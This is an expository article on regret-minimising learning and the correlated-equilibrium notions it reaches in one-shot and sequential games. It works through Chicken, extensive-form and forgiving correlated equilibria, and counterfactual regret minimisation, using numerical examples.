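# Regret minimisation and correlated equilibrium in sequential games, and what they guarantee for AI agents that negotiate or coordinate

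## Regret, correlated equilibrium and games with several moves

Suppose several AI agents meet repeatedly, and each adjusts its behaviour according to how much better it could have done so far. Will they settle into stable joint behaviour when each meeting consists of many moves, as in a negotiation?

A player's *regret* is the difference between what it would have earned by acting otherwise and what it did earn. *Regret minimisation* covers the learning methods that push average regret towards zero. By the late 1990s, game theorists had shown that if all players in a single-move game use the right kind of regret minimisation, the record of their play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a form of stable joint behaviour that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. This result is harder to extend to games with many moves and hidden information, largely because of their size.

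### One-shot games and correlated equilibrium

In a one-shot game, each player picks one action from a finite list at the same time as the others, and each player's payoff depends on all the actions picked. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player and possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Players who randomise do so independently of one another.

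In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. They can do worse by choosing independently than by correlating their choices. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver dares and the other yields, and in the third both randomise. If Column yields with probability p, Row gets 6p + 2(1 − p) from yielding and 7p from daring, and these are equal at p = 2/3. Both players then earn 14/3 on average, about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

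A *mediator* is a real or imagined device that draws a joint plan and privately recommends to each player its own part. Suppose it draws each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. If it recommends that Row dare, Row can infer that Column will yield, so daring gives Row 7 and yielding gives 6. If it recommends that Row yield, Column is equally likely to yield or to dare, so yielding gives Row 4 on average and daring gives 3.5. Row does best to follow either recommendation, and so does Column. Each gets 5 on average. No lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both players that much, because no equilibrium gives them more than 9.33 in total. The mediator can even give each player 5.25 by drawing the double yield half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. A player told to yield is then indifferent between yielding and daring, and the mediator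 cannot raise both players' payoffs any further. The same payoffs appear in the larger three-by-three game with which Aumann first made the point, as Forges and Ray (2024) recount in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*.

The general condition is short. Write ψ(j, b) for the probability that the mediator recommends action j to a given player and the combination b to the others, and u for that player's payoff. Then ψ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every pair of actions j and k,

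Σ ψ(j, b) · [u(k, b) − u(j, b)] ≤ 0, summing over all b.

In words, a player cannot raise their expected payoff by playing k whenever the recommendation is j, as long as the others follow their recommendations. For Row in Chicken, with j = yield and k = dare, the sum is 1/3 · (7 − 6) + 1/3 · (0 − 2) = −1/3.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these conditions, as the special case in which the players' actions are drawn independently. The conditions are linear in ψ, so a linear program can find a solution. By contrast, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player game. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, takes this as a reason to doubt that learning players could find one either.

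A weaker notion turns up constantly in work on learning. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a player must choose whether to deviate before seeing any recommendation. Forges and Ray illustrate it with a game from Moulin and Vial, who proposed the idea in 1978:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

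The only correlated equilibrium here is top and left, which gives each player 3. A mediator could instead pick one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability and recommend the matching action to each player. Following the recommendations gives 4 on average, while the best fixed action gives Row 8/3, so both players would agree in advance to follow them. This arrangement is stable only if the players commit before seeing their recommendations. If Row could see the recommendation "bottom" before deciding, it would know that Column is about to play right, and it would get 4 from top instead of 2 from bottom.

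### Three kinds of regret

Regret measures the same temptations in a record of actual play. Suppose Row and Column play the Moulin and Vial game four times. Each complete play is called an *episode*.

| Episode | Row played | Column played | Row earned | Top pays | Middle pays | Bottom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top | left | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | middle | centre | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | bottom | right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
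| 4 | top | centre | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | | 13 | 9 | 15 | 3 |

*External regret* is how much more Row would have earned by playing the best single action in every episode. That action is middle, which would have earned 15, so Row's external regret is 2, or 0.5 per episode.

*Internal regret* is the most a player could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played that action. Had Row played middle every time it played top, it would have lost 2 in episode 1 and gained 6 in episode 4. The net gain of 4 is the largest from any single replacement, so Row's internal regret is 4. *Swap regret* allows a different substitute for each action. Row would also gain 2 by replacing bottom with top, and would leave middle unchanged, so its swap regret is 6.

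Internal and swap regret differ in size but vanish together, because swap regret is never more than the number of actions times the largest internal regret. (Some authors, including Hartline, use "internal" as another name for swap regret.) External regret, however, can be absent when internal regret is positive. Over the first three episodes, Row earned 12 and no fixed action would have earned more than 8, so Row has no external regret. Yet replacing bottom with top would still have gained 2. If those three episodes were repeated forever, they would reproduce Moulin and Vial's mediator, which is stable against blind deviations but not against informed ones. This difference cannot arise in Chicken, because with only two actions the largest internal regret equals the external regret.

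All three measures hold Column's actions fixed, as if Column would have done the same whatever Row did. This causes no problem when describing a record of play, but it is a strong assumption when estimating how much Row could actually have earned.

### Why vanishing regret gives equilibrium

The link between regret and equilibrium takes a few lines. After t episodes, let z(j, b) be the share of them in which the player chose j and the others chose b. This z is the *empirical distribution of play*. The player's average internal regret for j against k is

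D(j, k) = (1/t) · Σ [u(k, b) − u(j, b)], summing over the episodes in which it played j.

All episodes with the same b contribute the same bracket, and there are t · z(j, b) of them. Collecting terms gives

D(j, k) = Σ z(j, b) · [u(k, b) − u(j, b)], summing over all b.

This is the left-hand side of the equilibrium condition, with z in place of ψ. So if no player's average internal regret exceeds some small ε, the record is a correlated equilibrium up to ε, and if all the regrets vanish, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The converse also holds. Hartline pictures a mediator who picks a past episode at random and recommends to each player what that player did in it. The same argument with external regret gives coarse correlated equilibrium.

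The argument holds however the players chose their actions and whether or not they were trying to reach an equilibrium, but it applies only to the record of play. Hartline gives the example of two players who take turns switching to the best reply in a variant of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for ties. They cycle forever through the six pairs of actions that are not ties. Their record converges to a correlated equilibrium, but their play from one episode to the next never settles down.

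### Learning rules that remove internal regret

What remains is to find a rule that makes the regrets vanish. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, gave a strikingly simple one. Let j be the action the player chose last, and let R(j, k) be D(j, k) if that is positive and zero otherwise. In the next episode the player

- switches to each other action k with probability R(j, k) / μ,
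- and otherwise plays j again.

The constant μ must be large enough that a player always has some probability of repeating its last action. Any number above 2M(m − 1) will do, where m is the number of actions and M is a bound on the size of the payoffs. In the record above, Row last played top. With M = 7 and m = 3, μ can be 30. Row's average regret for not having played middle is 4/4 = 1, so it switches to middle with probability 1/30. It does not switch to bottom, because bottom would have done worse, so it stays with top with probability 29/30.

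If every player follows this rule, the empirical distribution converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Each player needs to know its own payoffs and what everyone did, and has to store m(m − 1) regrets. Convergence can fail without the inertia. Hart and Mas-Colell describe two players who want to match each other's action, start out mismatched, and switch whenever a better action is available. Because they switch at the same moment, they never match.

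The record can converge to the set of correlated equilibria without approaching any single equilibrium. Under this rule, it either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises or keeps leaving the set, by ever smaller distances.

The rule also relies on everyone using it. Opponents who know that one player follows it can keep that player's regrets positive. A second version removes this weakness. The player treats the switching probabilities as a Markov chain (a process that jumps at random between actions) and draws its action from the distribution q that the chain leaves unchanged. For every action j, the flow in then equals the flow out:

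Σ q(k) · R(k, j) = q(j) · Σ R(j, k), summing over k on both sides.

To see why this works, we can multiply the regret the player expects to add for each pair in the next episode by the regret it already has for that pair. Summed over all pairs, these products are R(j, k) · q(j) · [u(k, b) − u(j, b)]. The total weight on any payoff u(j, b) in this sum is the flow into j minus the flow out of it, which is zero whatever b the opponents choose. The expected new regret therefore has no component in the direction of the old regret, and the average regret shrinks at a rate of about 1/√t. The player has to solve a system of linear equations in every episode to find q.

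A player that only wants to remove external regret can choose each action with probability proportional to the external regret for that action, where positive, and needs to store only m numbers, one per action. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell modified their rule for players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received. Such a player uses the episodes in which it played action k to estimate what k would have earned in other episodes. Any limit point of the empirical distribution is still a correlated equilibrium.

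*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) gave the first result of this kind, using a different method. Each player forecasts the other's next action and plays a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts must be *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

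In every episode where a player chose j, j was a best reply to the forecast. Because the forecasts are calibrated, their average over those episodes matches the opponent's actual frequencies. An action that is a best reply to each of several forecasts is also a best reply to their average. So j was a best reply to the opponent's actual frequencies over the episodes where the player chose it, which is again the correlated equilibrium condition.

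Foster and Vohra construct a randomised forecaster that stays calibrated whatever the opponent does, which no deterministic forecaster can do. How players break ties also matters. In matching pennies, two players who always forecast fifty-fifty are indifferent between heads and tails. If both play heads in even episodes and tails in odd ones, their forecasts are calibrated, but their record of play is not a correlated equilibrium. A fixed tie-breaking rule avoids this. Foster and Vohra also prove that, in almost every game, some pair of calibrated forecasting rules leads to any given correlated equilibrium. Calibration alone therefore does not determine which correlated equilibrium the players reach, and it cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

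### Why the players cannot simply learn Nash equilibrium

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled learning dynamic converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with only one such equilibrium. Learning is *uncoupled* if no player's rule depends on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their actions. This class is very broad and includes all the rules above.

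The second example has three players in a circle with two actions each, and each player wants to mismatch the next. In the only equilibrium, everyone randomises fifty-fifty. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the new equilibrium requires a slightly different mix from player 1, while the other two stay at one half. A dynamic that converges to this equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also be at rest at that point in the original game. This means that if player 1 drifts slightly from one half while the others stay there, the rule does not move player 1 back. The same holds for the other two players. The matrix that governs small movements around the original equilibrium therefore has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

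The theorem covers smooth dynamics in continuous time that respond to the players' current strategies. It does not rule out convergence to Nash equilibrium in special families of games. In two-player zero-sum games, a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's, and uncoupled learning does reach Nash equilibrium. Half in jest, Hart and Mas-Colell propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic. In regret-based learning, it enters through the shared history, because all players react to the same past and their actions become correlated without a mediator.

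### Game trees and the number of strategies

Negotiations, card games and most joint tasks take several moves. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard model of such games, a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is an action by a player or by chance, and payoffs come at the end of each path. An *information set* is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. *Perfect recall* means that players never forget their own earlier moves and observations.

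For example, suppose a buyer and a seller haggle over a used machine. Chance first determines whether the machine is sound, and only the seller sees the result. In each round the seller asks a high or a low price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. A refusal leads to the next round, up to some limit. After a high opening price, the buyer cannot tell the position with a sound machine from the one with a faulty machine, so the two form a single information set for the buyer. With perfect recall, the buyer in round two still knows the price it refused in round one, so each sequence of prices leads to its own information set.

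A player's *strategy* is a plan that specifies an action at each of the player's information sets. Any game tree therefore becomes a one-shot game when each player picks a strategy before the first move. The theorems above apply to that game unchanged, which solves the problem in principle.

In practice the list of strategies is too long to work with. A player with k information sets and two actions at each has 2^k strategies, and the switching rule requires a regret for every ordered pair of them.

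| Rounds of haggling | Buyer's information sets | Strategies | Internal regrets to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 4,032 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 268,419,072 |
| 4 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

Some of these strategies differ only in what the buyer would do after a price it has already accepted. Merging them still leaves 458,329 distinct plans after four rounds and about 210 billion after five.

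Time is a problem as well as memory, especially for swap regret. With m strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, the classical bounds that Hartline reviews put average external regret after n episodes at no more than 2√(ln m / n), and swap regret at no more than 2√(m ln m / n). If the buyer in the four-round game can see after each episode what every strategy would have earned, these bounds guarantee external regret below 0.1 after about 8,300 episodes, but guarantee the same for swap regret only after about nine trillion. Coarse correlated equilibrium remains a realistic target in large games because the number of strategies enters the external-regret bound only through its logarithm, which grows in proportion to the number of information sets. Even so, a learner that handles strategies one by one must keep track of a billion of them.

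A method can avoid tracking every strategy by learning separately at each information set. The buyer has a billion strategies but only 30 information sets with two actions each, so such a method would track only 60 actions. Counterfactual regret minimisation does this for external regret, and it underlies much of the success of computer poker. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria*, Hugh Zhang (2020) asks whether the same approach works for internal regret, which would extend Hart and Mas-Colell's result to games with many moves. The exponential number of incentive constraints is an obstacle as long as the mediator reveals the whole strategy at the start, so Zhang begins by having the mediator recommend one move at a time.

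## When recommendations arrive and what a player may do after ignoring one

A mediator that recommends one move at a time must either stop advising a player who ignores a recommendation or keep advising them. This choice and the timing of the advice lead to several extensions of correlated equilibrium, and a distribution that is stable under one may not be stable under another.

In every version of correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a complete joint strategy before play begins, with a recommended action for every information set. The versions differ in which recommendations a player may see, and when.

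### Seeing the whole plan or one move at a time

In a *normal-form correlated equilibrium* (NFCE), each player sees all its recommendations before the first move. This is the ordinary correlated equilibrium, with whole strategies in place of actions. The condition is demanding because a player who has seen its whole plan may learn a good deal about what the others will do, and can use that knowledge from the first move.

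A mediator that releases its advice gradually can therefore support outcomes that no NFCE can. Forges and Ray retell an example by the economist Roger Myerson. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 3, or continue. If player 1 continues, both players choose at the same time:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator recommends that player 1 continue, and then tosses a fair coin to choose between bottom-left and top-right. Each player gets 4.5 on average. If player 1 opened every envelope at the start, it would read "continue, then play top" half the time. That plan gives player 1 at most 2, so it would stop and take 3 instead. No NFCE can include this plan, so player 2 cannot expect more than 3 in any NFCE.

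Now suppose player 1 learns the result of the toss only after continuing. At the first move, continuing is worth 4.5 and stopping is worth 3, so player 1 continues. If the recommendation is then "top", player 1 can no longer stop, and it follows the recommendation because top gives it 2 and bottom gives it 0. The arrangement works only because player 1 does not know the result at its first move.

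### Losing the advice or keeping it

Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced the *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (EFCE) in 2008. In an EFCE, a player sees each recommendation only on reaching the information set it applies to. In the usual definition, a player who ignores a recommendation receives no more of them and must choose the rest of its moves itself, while the other players continue to receive theirs. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) still uses this definition.

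To write the condition down, let ψ(s) be the probability that the mediator draws the joint strategy s. For an information set I and an action a, let O(s, I, a) be 1 if play under s passes through I and s recommends a there, and 0 otherwise. Write u(I, s′, s) for the payoff of the player who moves at I if that player makes whatever moves lead to I and then follows s′, while everyone else follows s throughout. If the player follows s from I onwards, the payoff is u(I, s). In the notation of Hugh Zhang, ψ is an EFCE if, for every I, every a and every alternative strategy s′,

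Σ ψ(s) · O(s, I, a) · [u(I, s′, s) − u(I, s)] ≤ 0, summing over all s.

In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), no player gains by obeying up to information set I, seeing the recommendation a, and then switching to a fixed plan s′ for the rest of the episode. Ignoring all advice from the first move is a special case, so every EFCE is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the coarse version of EFCE, a player who reaches I must decide, before seeing the recommendation there, whether to stop following the mediator.

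The *agent-form correlated equilibrium*, which Hugh Zhang traces to work by Forges in 1986, treats a player as a team of agents, one at each information set. Each agent chooses only its own action and expects all the others to obey their recommendations, including those who act later for the same player. A deviation therefore changes one action at one information set, after which the player follows recommendations again. The condition is the same as for EFCE, except that s with one action changed replaces the fixed plan s′.

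Morrill and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of deviation with a driver who receives route recommendations. An EFCE deviator follows the route to some part of the city and ignores it for the rest of the trip, so it can change many moves but loses the advice. An agent-form deviator ignores the route at a single junction and then follows it again, which keeps the advice but changes only one move. Two small games show that each deviator can find gains that the other cannot.

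The game *In or Out*, from von Stengel and Forges, has a single player who chooses In or Out, and who chooses again after In. Choosing Out at any point ends the game with a payoff of 0, and choosing In twice gives 1. Suppose the mediator recommends Out both times. Changing only one of the two actions still gives 0, so this is an agent-form correlated equilibrium. It is not an EFCE, because a player who ignores the first recommendation can choose In twice and get 1.

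In the other direction, Morrill and colleagues use an extended battle of the sexes. Player 1 first privately picks normal or upgraded seats for both players, at no extra cost. Each player then chooses event X or event Y without seeing the other's choice. Both get 0 if they choose different events. If they meet, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| | Both at X | Both at Y |
|---|---|---|
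| **Normal seats** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Upgraded seats** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |

The mediator always recommends normal seats, and it sends both players to X or both to Y with equal probability. Player 1 gets 1.5 on average. Under the EFCE rules, if player 1 upgrades, it must then pick an event without a recommendation. If it upgrades and always goes to Y, it gains 1 when the mediator has sent player 2 to Y (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 when the mediator has sent player 2 to X (0 instead of 1). The sum in the EFCE condition is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0. Upgrading and always going to X does worse. No other deviation is profitable for either player, so the distribution is an EFCE. An agent-form deviator, however, can upgrade and still receive and follow the recommendation of an event. It then meets player 2 every time and gets 2.5 on average.

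So under the usual definition, neither EFCE nor agent-form equilibrium implies the other. This conflicts with part of Hugh Zhang's ordering, which ranks agent-form equilibrium as the weakest notion, below EFCE. Yet the formulas in Hugh Zhang's own paper confirm Morrill and colleagues' result that the distribution in the seating game satisfies the condition for EFCE but violates the one for agent-form equilibrium. The notions that Hugh Zhang ranks above these two do imply both.

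### What the extensive-form notion was meant to be

Von Stengel and Forges had concluded that every EFCE is an agent-form equilibrium, which is true under their reading of the definition. Von Stengel told Morrill and colleagues in 2020 that players in an EFCE were meant to receive a recommendation at every information set, whatever they had done before. On that reading, player 1 can upgrade and still learn where to go, so the distribution in the seating game is not an EFCE.

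Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, explain how the meaning of EFCE changed. If recommendations continue after a player deviates, the player can base each move on every recommendation it has seen so far. With n actions at each of d earlier moves, there are n^d possible combinations, so the number grows exponentially with the length of the game. Von Stengel and Forges also discussed *reduced* strategies, which leave out information sets that the player cannot reach by following its earlier recommendations. In the seating game, a reduced strategy that recommends normal seats has no recommendation for the event choice after an upgrade, so advice in effect stops for a player who upgrades. With reduced strategies, the number of cases to track grows only linearly with the length of the game, which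 makes EFCE efficient to compute. Miroslav Dudík and Geoffrey Gordon codified this version in 2009, and it became the convention.

*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) still calls its definition, in which the advice stops, equivalent to the original, but that is true only for reduced strategies, not full ones. Forges and Ray, one of whom co-invented EFCE, write that it still lacks firm foundations, though they also note its remarkable properties for computation and learning. The case for letting the advice stop seems mainly computational. A real mediator might stop advising a player who disobeys, but public signals, such as announcements, would normally keep arriving.

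*Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) defines a scale between the two readings. In a K-EFCE, a player stops receiving advice only after ignoring K recommendations. With K = 1 this is the usual EFCE. If K is at least the number of moves a player can make, the player receives advice at every move, however often it ignores it. The distribution in the seating game is a K-EFCE for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because player 1 can then ignore the advice on seats and still see where player 2 is going.

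### Advice that keeps coming, and advice worth following

Forges had already studied continuing advice in 1986, under the name *autonomous correlated equilibrium*. The device that sends the signals is called autonomous because each signal may depend on its earlier signals but not on what the players do or know. The device need not be a mediator. Hugh Zhang gives the example of politicians in quarantine who receive a briefing every morning and vote by post. They cannot easily talk to one another, but a coalition could agree to vote no whenever it rains. A member who breaks the agreement one day can still see the weather the next day, and so still receives the later signals.

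There are two versions of this notion. In the one Forges and Ray describe, each player learns at every stage what to do in each position it might be in at that stage. In Hugh Zhang's version, a player sees only the recommendation for the information set it has actually reached. Under Forges and Ray's version, a seller who knows the used machine is sound would also see what price the mediator would have recommended for a faulty one, and this could hint at what the buyer has been told. The seller doesn't get that hint under Hugh Zhang's version, which is therefore easier to satisfy. Hugh Zhang's version imposes the same condition as EFCE with continuing advice, for which Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues suggest the name "behavioral correlated equilibrium".

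Stating the condition takes two more definitions. A player's *signal history* at I is the list of recommendations it has received at its information sets on the way to I, including the one at I itself. A *deviation plan* d names an action for every information set and every signal history there, so a player using it can continue to respond to advice after ignoring some. Let O(s, I) be 1 if play under s passes through I, and 0 otherwise. Then ψ is an autonomous correlated equilibrium if, for every information set I, every signal history σ at I and every deviation plan d,

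Σ ψ(s) · O(s, I) · [u(I, d, s) − u(I, s)] ≤ 0, where the sum is over the joint strategies s that give the signal history σ at I.

Every EFCE deviation is a deviation plan that ignores later signals, and every agent-form deviation is a deviation plan that changes a single action. An autonomous correlated equilibrium is therefore both an EFCE and an agent-form equilibrium.

This condition checks only information sets on the path of play, meaning those that the players reach when everyone obeys. It ensures that nobody wants to leave the path, but it does not ensure that the advice is any good for a player who has left it. Hugh Zhang's *forgiving correlated equilibrium* adds this requirement by changing one letter:

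The condition is Σ ψ(s) · R(s, I) · [u(I, d, s) − u(I, s)] ≤ 0 for the same I, σ and d, with the same sum.

R(s, I), where R stands for "reachable", is 1 if the player who moves at I could get there by its own choices while everyone else follows s. If the player has obeyed every recommendation on the way to I, then O and R are equal, so the forgiving notion keeps all the autonomous conditions. It also adds conditions for signal histories that include a recommendation the player must have ignored to reach I.

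In the seating game, for instance, if player 1 upgrades against advice and then reads "go to Y", their signal history is (normal seats, Y). Players who follow the recommendations never reach the information set where this happens, so O is 0. Player 1 can reach it alone, so R is 1. A forgiving mediator must give player 1 the best possible advice there too.

### Why forgiving and normal-form equilibria differ

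A forgiving correlated equilibrium need not be an NFCE, even though it imposes the strictest conditions of all the equilibrium notions that release advice gradually.

Suppose player 2 secretly sets a coin to heads or tails and earns the same either way. Player 1 can decline a bet on heads and get 0.6, or accept it and get 1 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. After deciding, but before learning the result, player 1 also names a side of the coin and gets another 0.1 if correct. The mediator picks heads or tails with equal probability and recommends that side to player 2. It recommends that player 1 decline the bet and then name the same side.

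When these recommendations arrive one at a time, "decline" reveals nothing about the coin. The bet is worth only 0.5 on average, so player 1 declines it. The next recommendation reveals the coin, but by then player 1 can no longer bet. That recommendation is just as accurate if player 1 ignored the first one and bet, so following it is still optimal, and the equilibrium is forgiving. If player 1 instead saw its whole plan at the start, it would know the coin before deciding on the bet. Whenever the plan was to name heads, player 1 would bet and get 1 instead of 0.6. Its average payoff would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, so this distribution is not an NFCE.

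An NFCE also doesn't have to be forgiving, because it may contain bad advice off the path. Morrill and colleagues add an opening move to the seating game, in which player 1 can opt out for 3. The mediator's plan recommends opting out and, in case player 1 plays anyway, normal seats followed by X or Y with equal probability, as before. Player 1 cannot earn more than 3 in the seating game, even if it knows in advance which event player 2 will attend, so it has no reason to deviate and the distribution is an NFCE. But if player 1 enters the game, following the rest of the plan gives it 1.5 on average, while upgrading the seats and then following the plan gives 2.5. Player 1 can reach this point on its own, so the forgiving condition fails there.

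The mediator can repair such advice by replacing every bad recommendation off the path with the player's best action given its signal history at that point. Nothing changes for players who obey. A player who deviates learns no more than before and could have worked out advice at least as good from the old signals, so deviating is no more attractive than it was. A forgiving correlated equilibrium can therefore produce any outcome that an autonomous one can. This includes every NFCE outcome, since every NFCE is also an autonomous equilibrium.

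### Route planners and empty threats

Hugh Zhang compares the forgiving mediator to Google Maps. Drivers usually do best to take the suggested route, but if they miss a turn, Google Maps finds the best route from where they are. An EFCE mediator would instead stop giving directions. Zhang says the comparison is only approximate. Google Maps calculates a new route after the wrong turn, whereas the forgiving mediator draws its advice for every possible wrong turn before the trip begins and does not redraw the other players' strategies when one player strays.

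A forgiving equilibrium resembles *subgame perfection*, which requires players to act optimally in every part of the game that could be played separately, however they reached it. But it assumes that at most one player ever deviates, so it tests only the advice a player receives after its own mistakes, not another player's.

This affects whether a mediator can rely on empty threats. Suppose a buyer and a seller haggle for a single round over a machine that both know is worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. The seller can ask for 8 or for 3. The mediator recommends that the seller ask for 3, and that the buyer accept 3 but refuse 8. The seller obeys, because it earns 3 by asking for 3 and nothing by asking for 8. But a buyer who faced a price of 8 would gain 2 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so the threat to refuse is empty. Subgame perfection rules out this threat, and the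 seller would then ask for 8. The forgiving condition allows the threat, because the buyer can face a price of 8 only if the seller has deviated. R is therefore 0 at the buyer's information set, and any recommendation there satisfies the condition.

### Counterfactual equilibria

Morrill and colleagues define the *counterfactual deviation* to describe what counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind strong poker programs, achieves when several learners use it. In this deviation, a player picks a target information set and ignores all recommendations on the way there. At the target it may change the action once more, and from then on it follows recommendations. A driver who deviates this way ignores the suggested route until reaching a certain part of the city, then follows directions from there. A *counterfactual correlated equilibrium* is a distribution in which no player gains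 by such a deviation. In the coarse version, the player chooses its action at the target before seeing the recommendation there.

Counterfactual deviations find the gains in both earlier games. They can change two moves in a row, which is enough for In or Out, and they can return to the mediator's advice after upgrading the seats. But they cannot make use of information in the recommendations they skip. Morrill and colleagues show this with an extended version of matching pennies. Player 1 privately decides whether to aim for a match or a mismatch, and then both players choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if it achieves its aim and −1 if it fails. The mediator chooses between two plans with equal probability:

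| Player 1's aim | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | tails | heads | 1 |
| Match | heads | tails | −1 |

Whenever the mediator tells player 1 to aim for a match, player 2 plays tails. Player 1 could follow the advice about the aim, always play tails, and get 1 every time. An EFCE deviator or an agent-form deviator can do this, but a counterfactual deviator cannot, because to change its move after "match" it has to aim for a match whatever the mediator recommends. Player 2 still plays heads half the time, so player 1's average stays at 0.

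Revan MacQueen found an even more basic gap, which led Morrill and colleagues to correct their paper. In a game that shows the gap, player 1 can stop and get 1, or continue. If it continues, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 sees the choice. Player 1 then also chooses, getting 2 for right and −2 for left, whatever player 2 chose. The mediator tells player 1 to stop, and to play left if it continues anyway. It recommends left and right to player 2 equally often. Player 1 would get 2 every time if it continued and played right. But a counterfactual deviation can correct the bad advice at only one of player 1's two later information sets, one for each choice by player 2. It therefore earns 0 on average, less than the 1 from stopping. So a counterfactual equilibrium may not even be a coarse correlated equilibrium.

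To fix this, Morrill and colleagues propose applying the test from every information set onwards, as well as from the start of the game, which they call *observable sequential rationality*. The bad advice in MacQueen's game fails this test because right beats left at each of player 1's later information sets. Like the forgiving condition, the test covers the information sets a player could have reached while the others obeyed. The NFCE with bad advice about seats also fails, so counterfactual regret minimisation meets a standard that some full correlated equilibria do not. The forgiving condition is stricter because it must hold for each signal history separately, not just on average over all of them.

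Morrill and colleagues conclude that none of the notions they consider tractable implies all the others. The forgiving notion does imply all the gradual ones, but a learner aiming for it must distinguish many signal histories. For example, the buyer in the four-round haggle may have received any of eight combinations of earlier recommendations by its last decision. The table compares the notions, using Hugh Zhang's version of autonomous equilibrium and the version of EFCE in which advice stops.

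| Notion | When a player sees recommendations | What happens after it ignores one | Which other notions it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Only after committing to follow them | It must opt out before seeing any | None |
| Agent-form | At each information set it reaches | Advice continues, but it can change only one action | None |
| Counterfactual | From a target information set onwards | It ignores advice up to the target, then follows it | None |
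| EFCE | At each information set it reaches | Advice stops | Coarse |
| Autonomous | At each information set it reaches | Advice continues but may be bad | Coarse, agent-form, counterfactual, EFCE |
| Forgiving | At each information set it reaches | Advice continues and is still optimal to follow | All except NFCE |
| NFCE | All before the first move | It already knows the rest of its plan, which may be bad | All except forgiving |

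## The learning rule that converges to forgiving correlated equilibria

Hugh Zhang's procedure splits a sequential game into many small decisions and lets a player learn each one separately. This approach comes from counterfactual regret minimisation, and the procedure adapts it to internal regret by keeping separate regrets for every signal history.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The learner keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set.

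For an episode t and an information set I, let p(t, I) be the probability that the other players and chance act in such a way that the learner can reach I. Let u(t, I) be what the learner would earn by playing to reach I and then following its strategy for that episode, and let u(t, I, b) be the same with action b at I. After T episodes, the *counterfactual regret* for b at I is

r(I, b) = (1/T) · Σ p(t, I) · [u(t, I, b) − u(t, I)], summing over the T episodes.

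The learner's own probability of reaching I does not appear in the formula, so regret builds up even at information sets that the learner never visits. In the game In or Out, a learner that plans to choose Out twice earns 0. Changing only the first move to In would still earn 0, so there is no regret at the first move. At the second move, In would have earned 1, so the regret there is 1. Once the learner switches its plan for the second move to In, choosing In at the first move would earn 1, so regret appears there too.

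The central theorem is that external regret over the whole game is at most

Σ r⁺(I), summing over the learner's information sets,

where r⁺(I) is the largest counterfactual regret at I, or zero if none is positive. The proof splits the gain from a new strategy. From I onwards, a new strategy consists of a new action at I and new behaviour at the information sets that come next. The new action alone gains at most r⁺(I). The remaining gain is at most the sum of the best gains available from each of the next information sets onwards, and the same split applies to each of those until the tree ends. Perfect recall ensures that different actions lead to different later information sets, so no regret enters the sum twice.

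The learner can therefore treat each information set as a small repeated game, choosing actions with probability proportional to their positive counterfactual regret. After T episodes, its average external regret is at most Δ · k · √m / √T, where k is the number of information sets, m is the maximum number of actions at each, and Δ is the range of payoffs.

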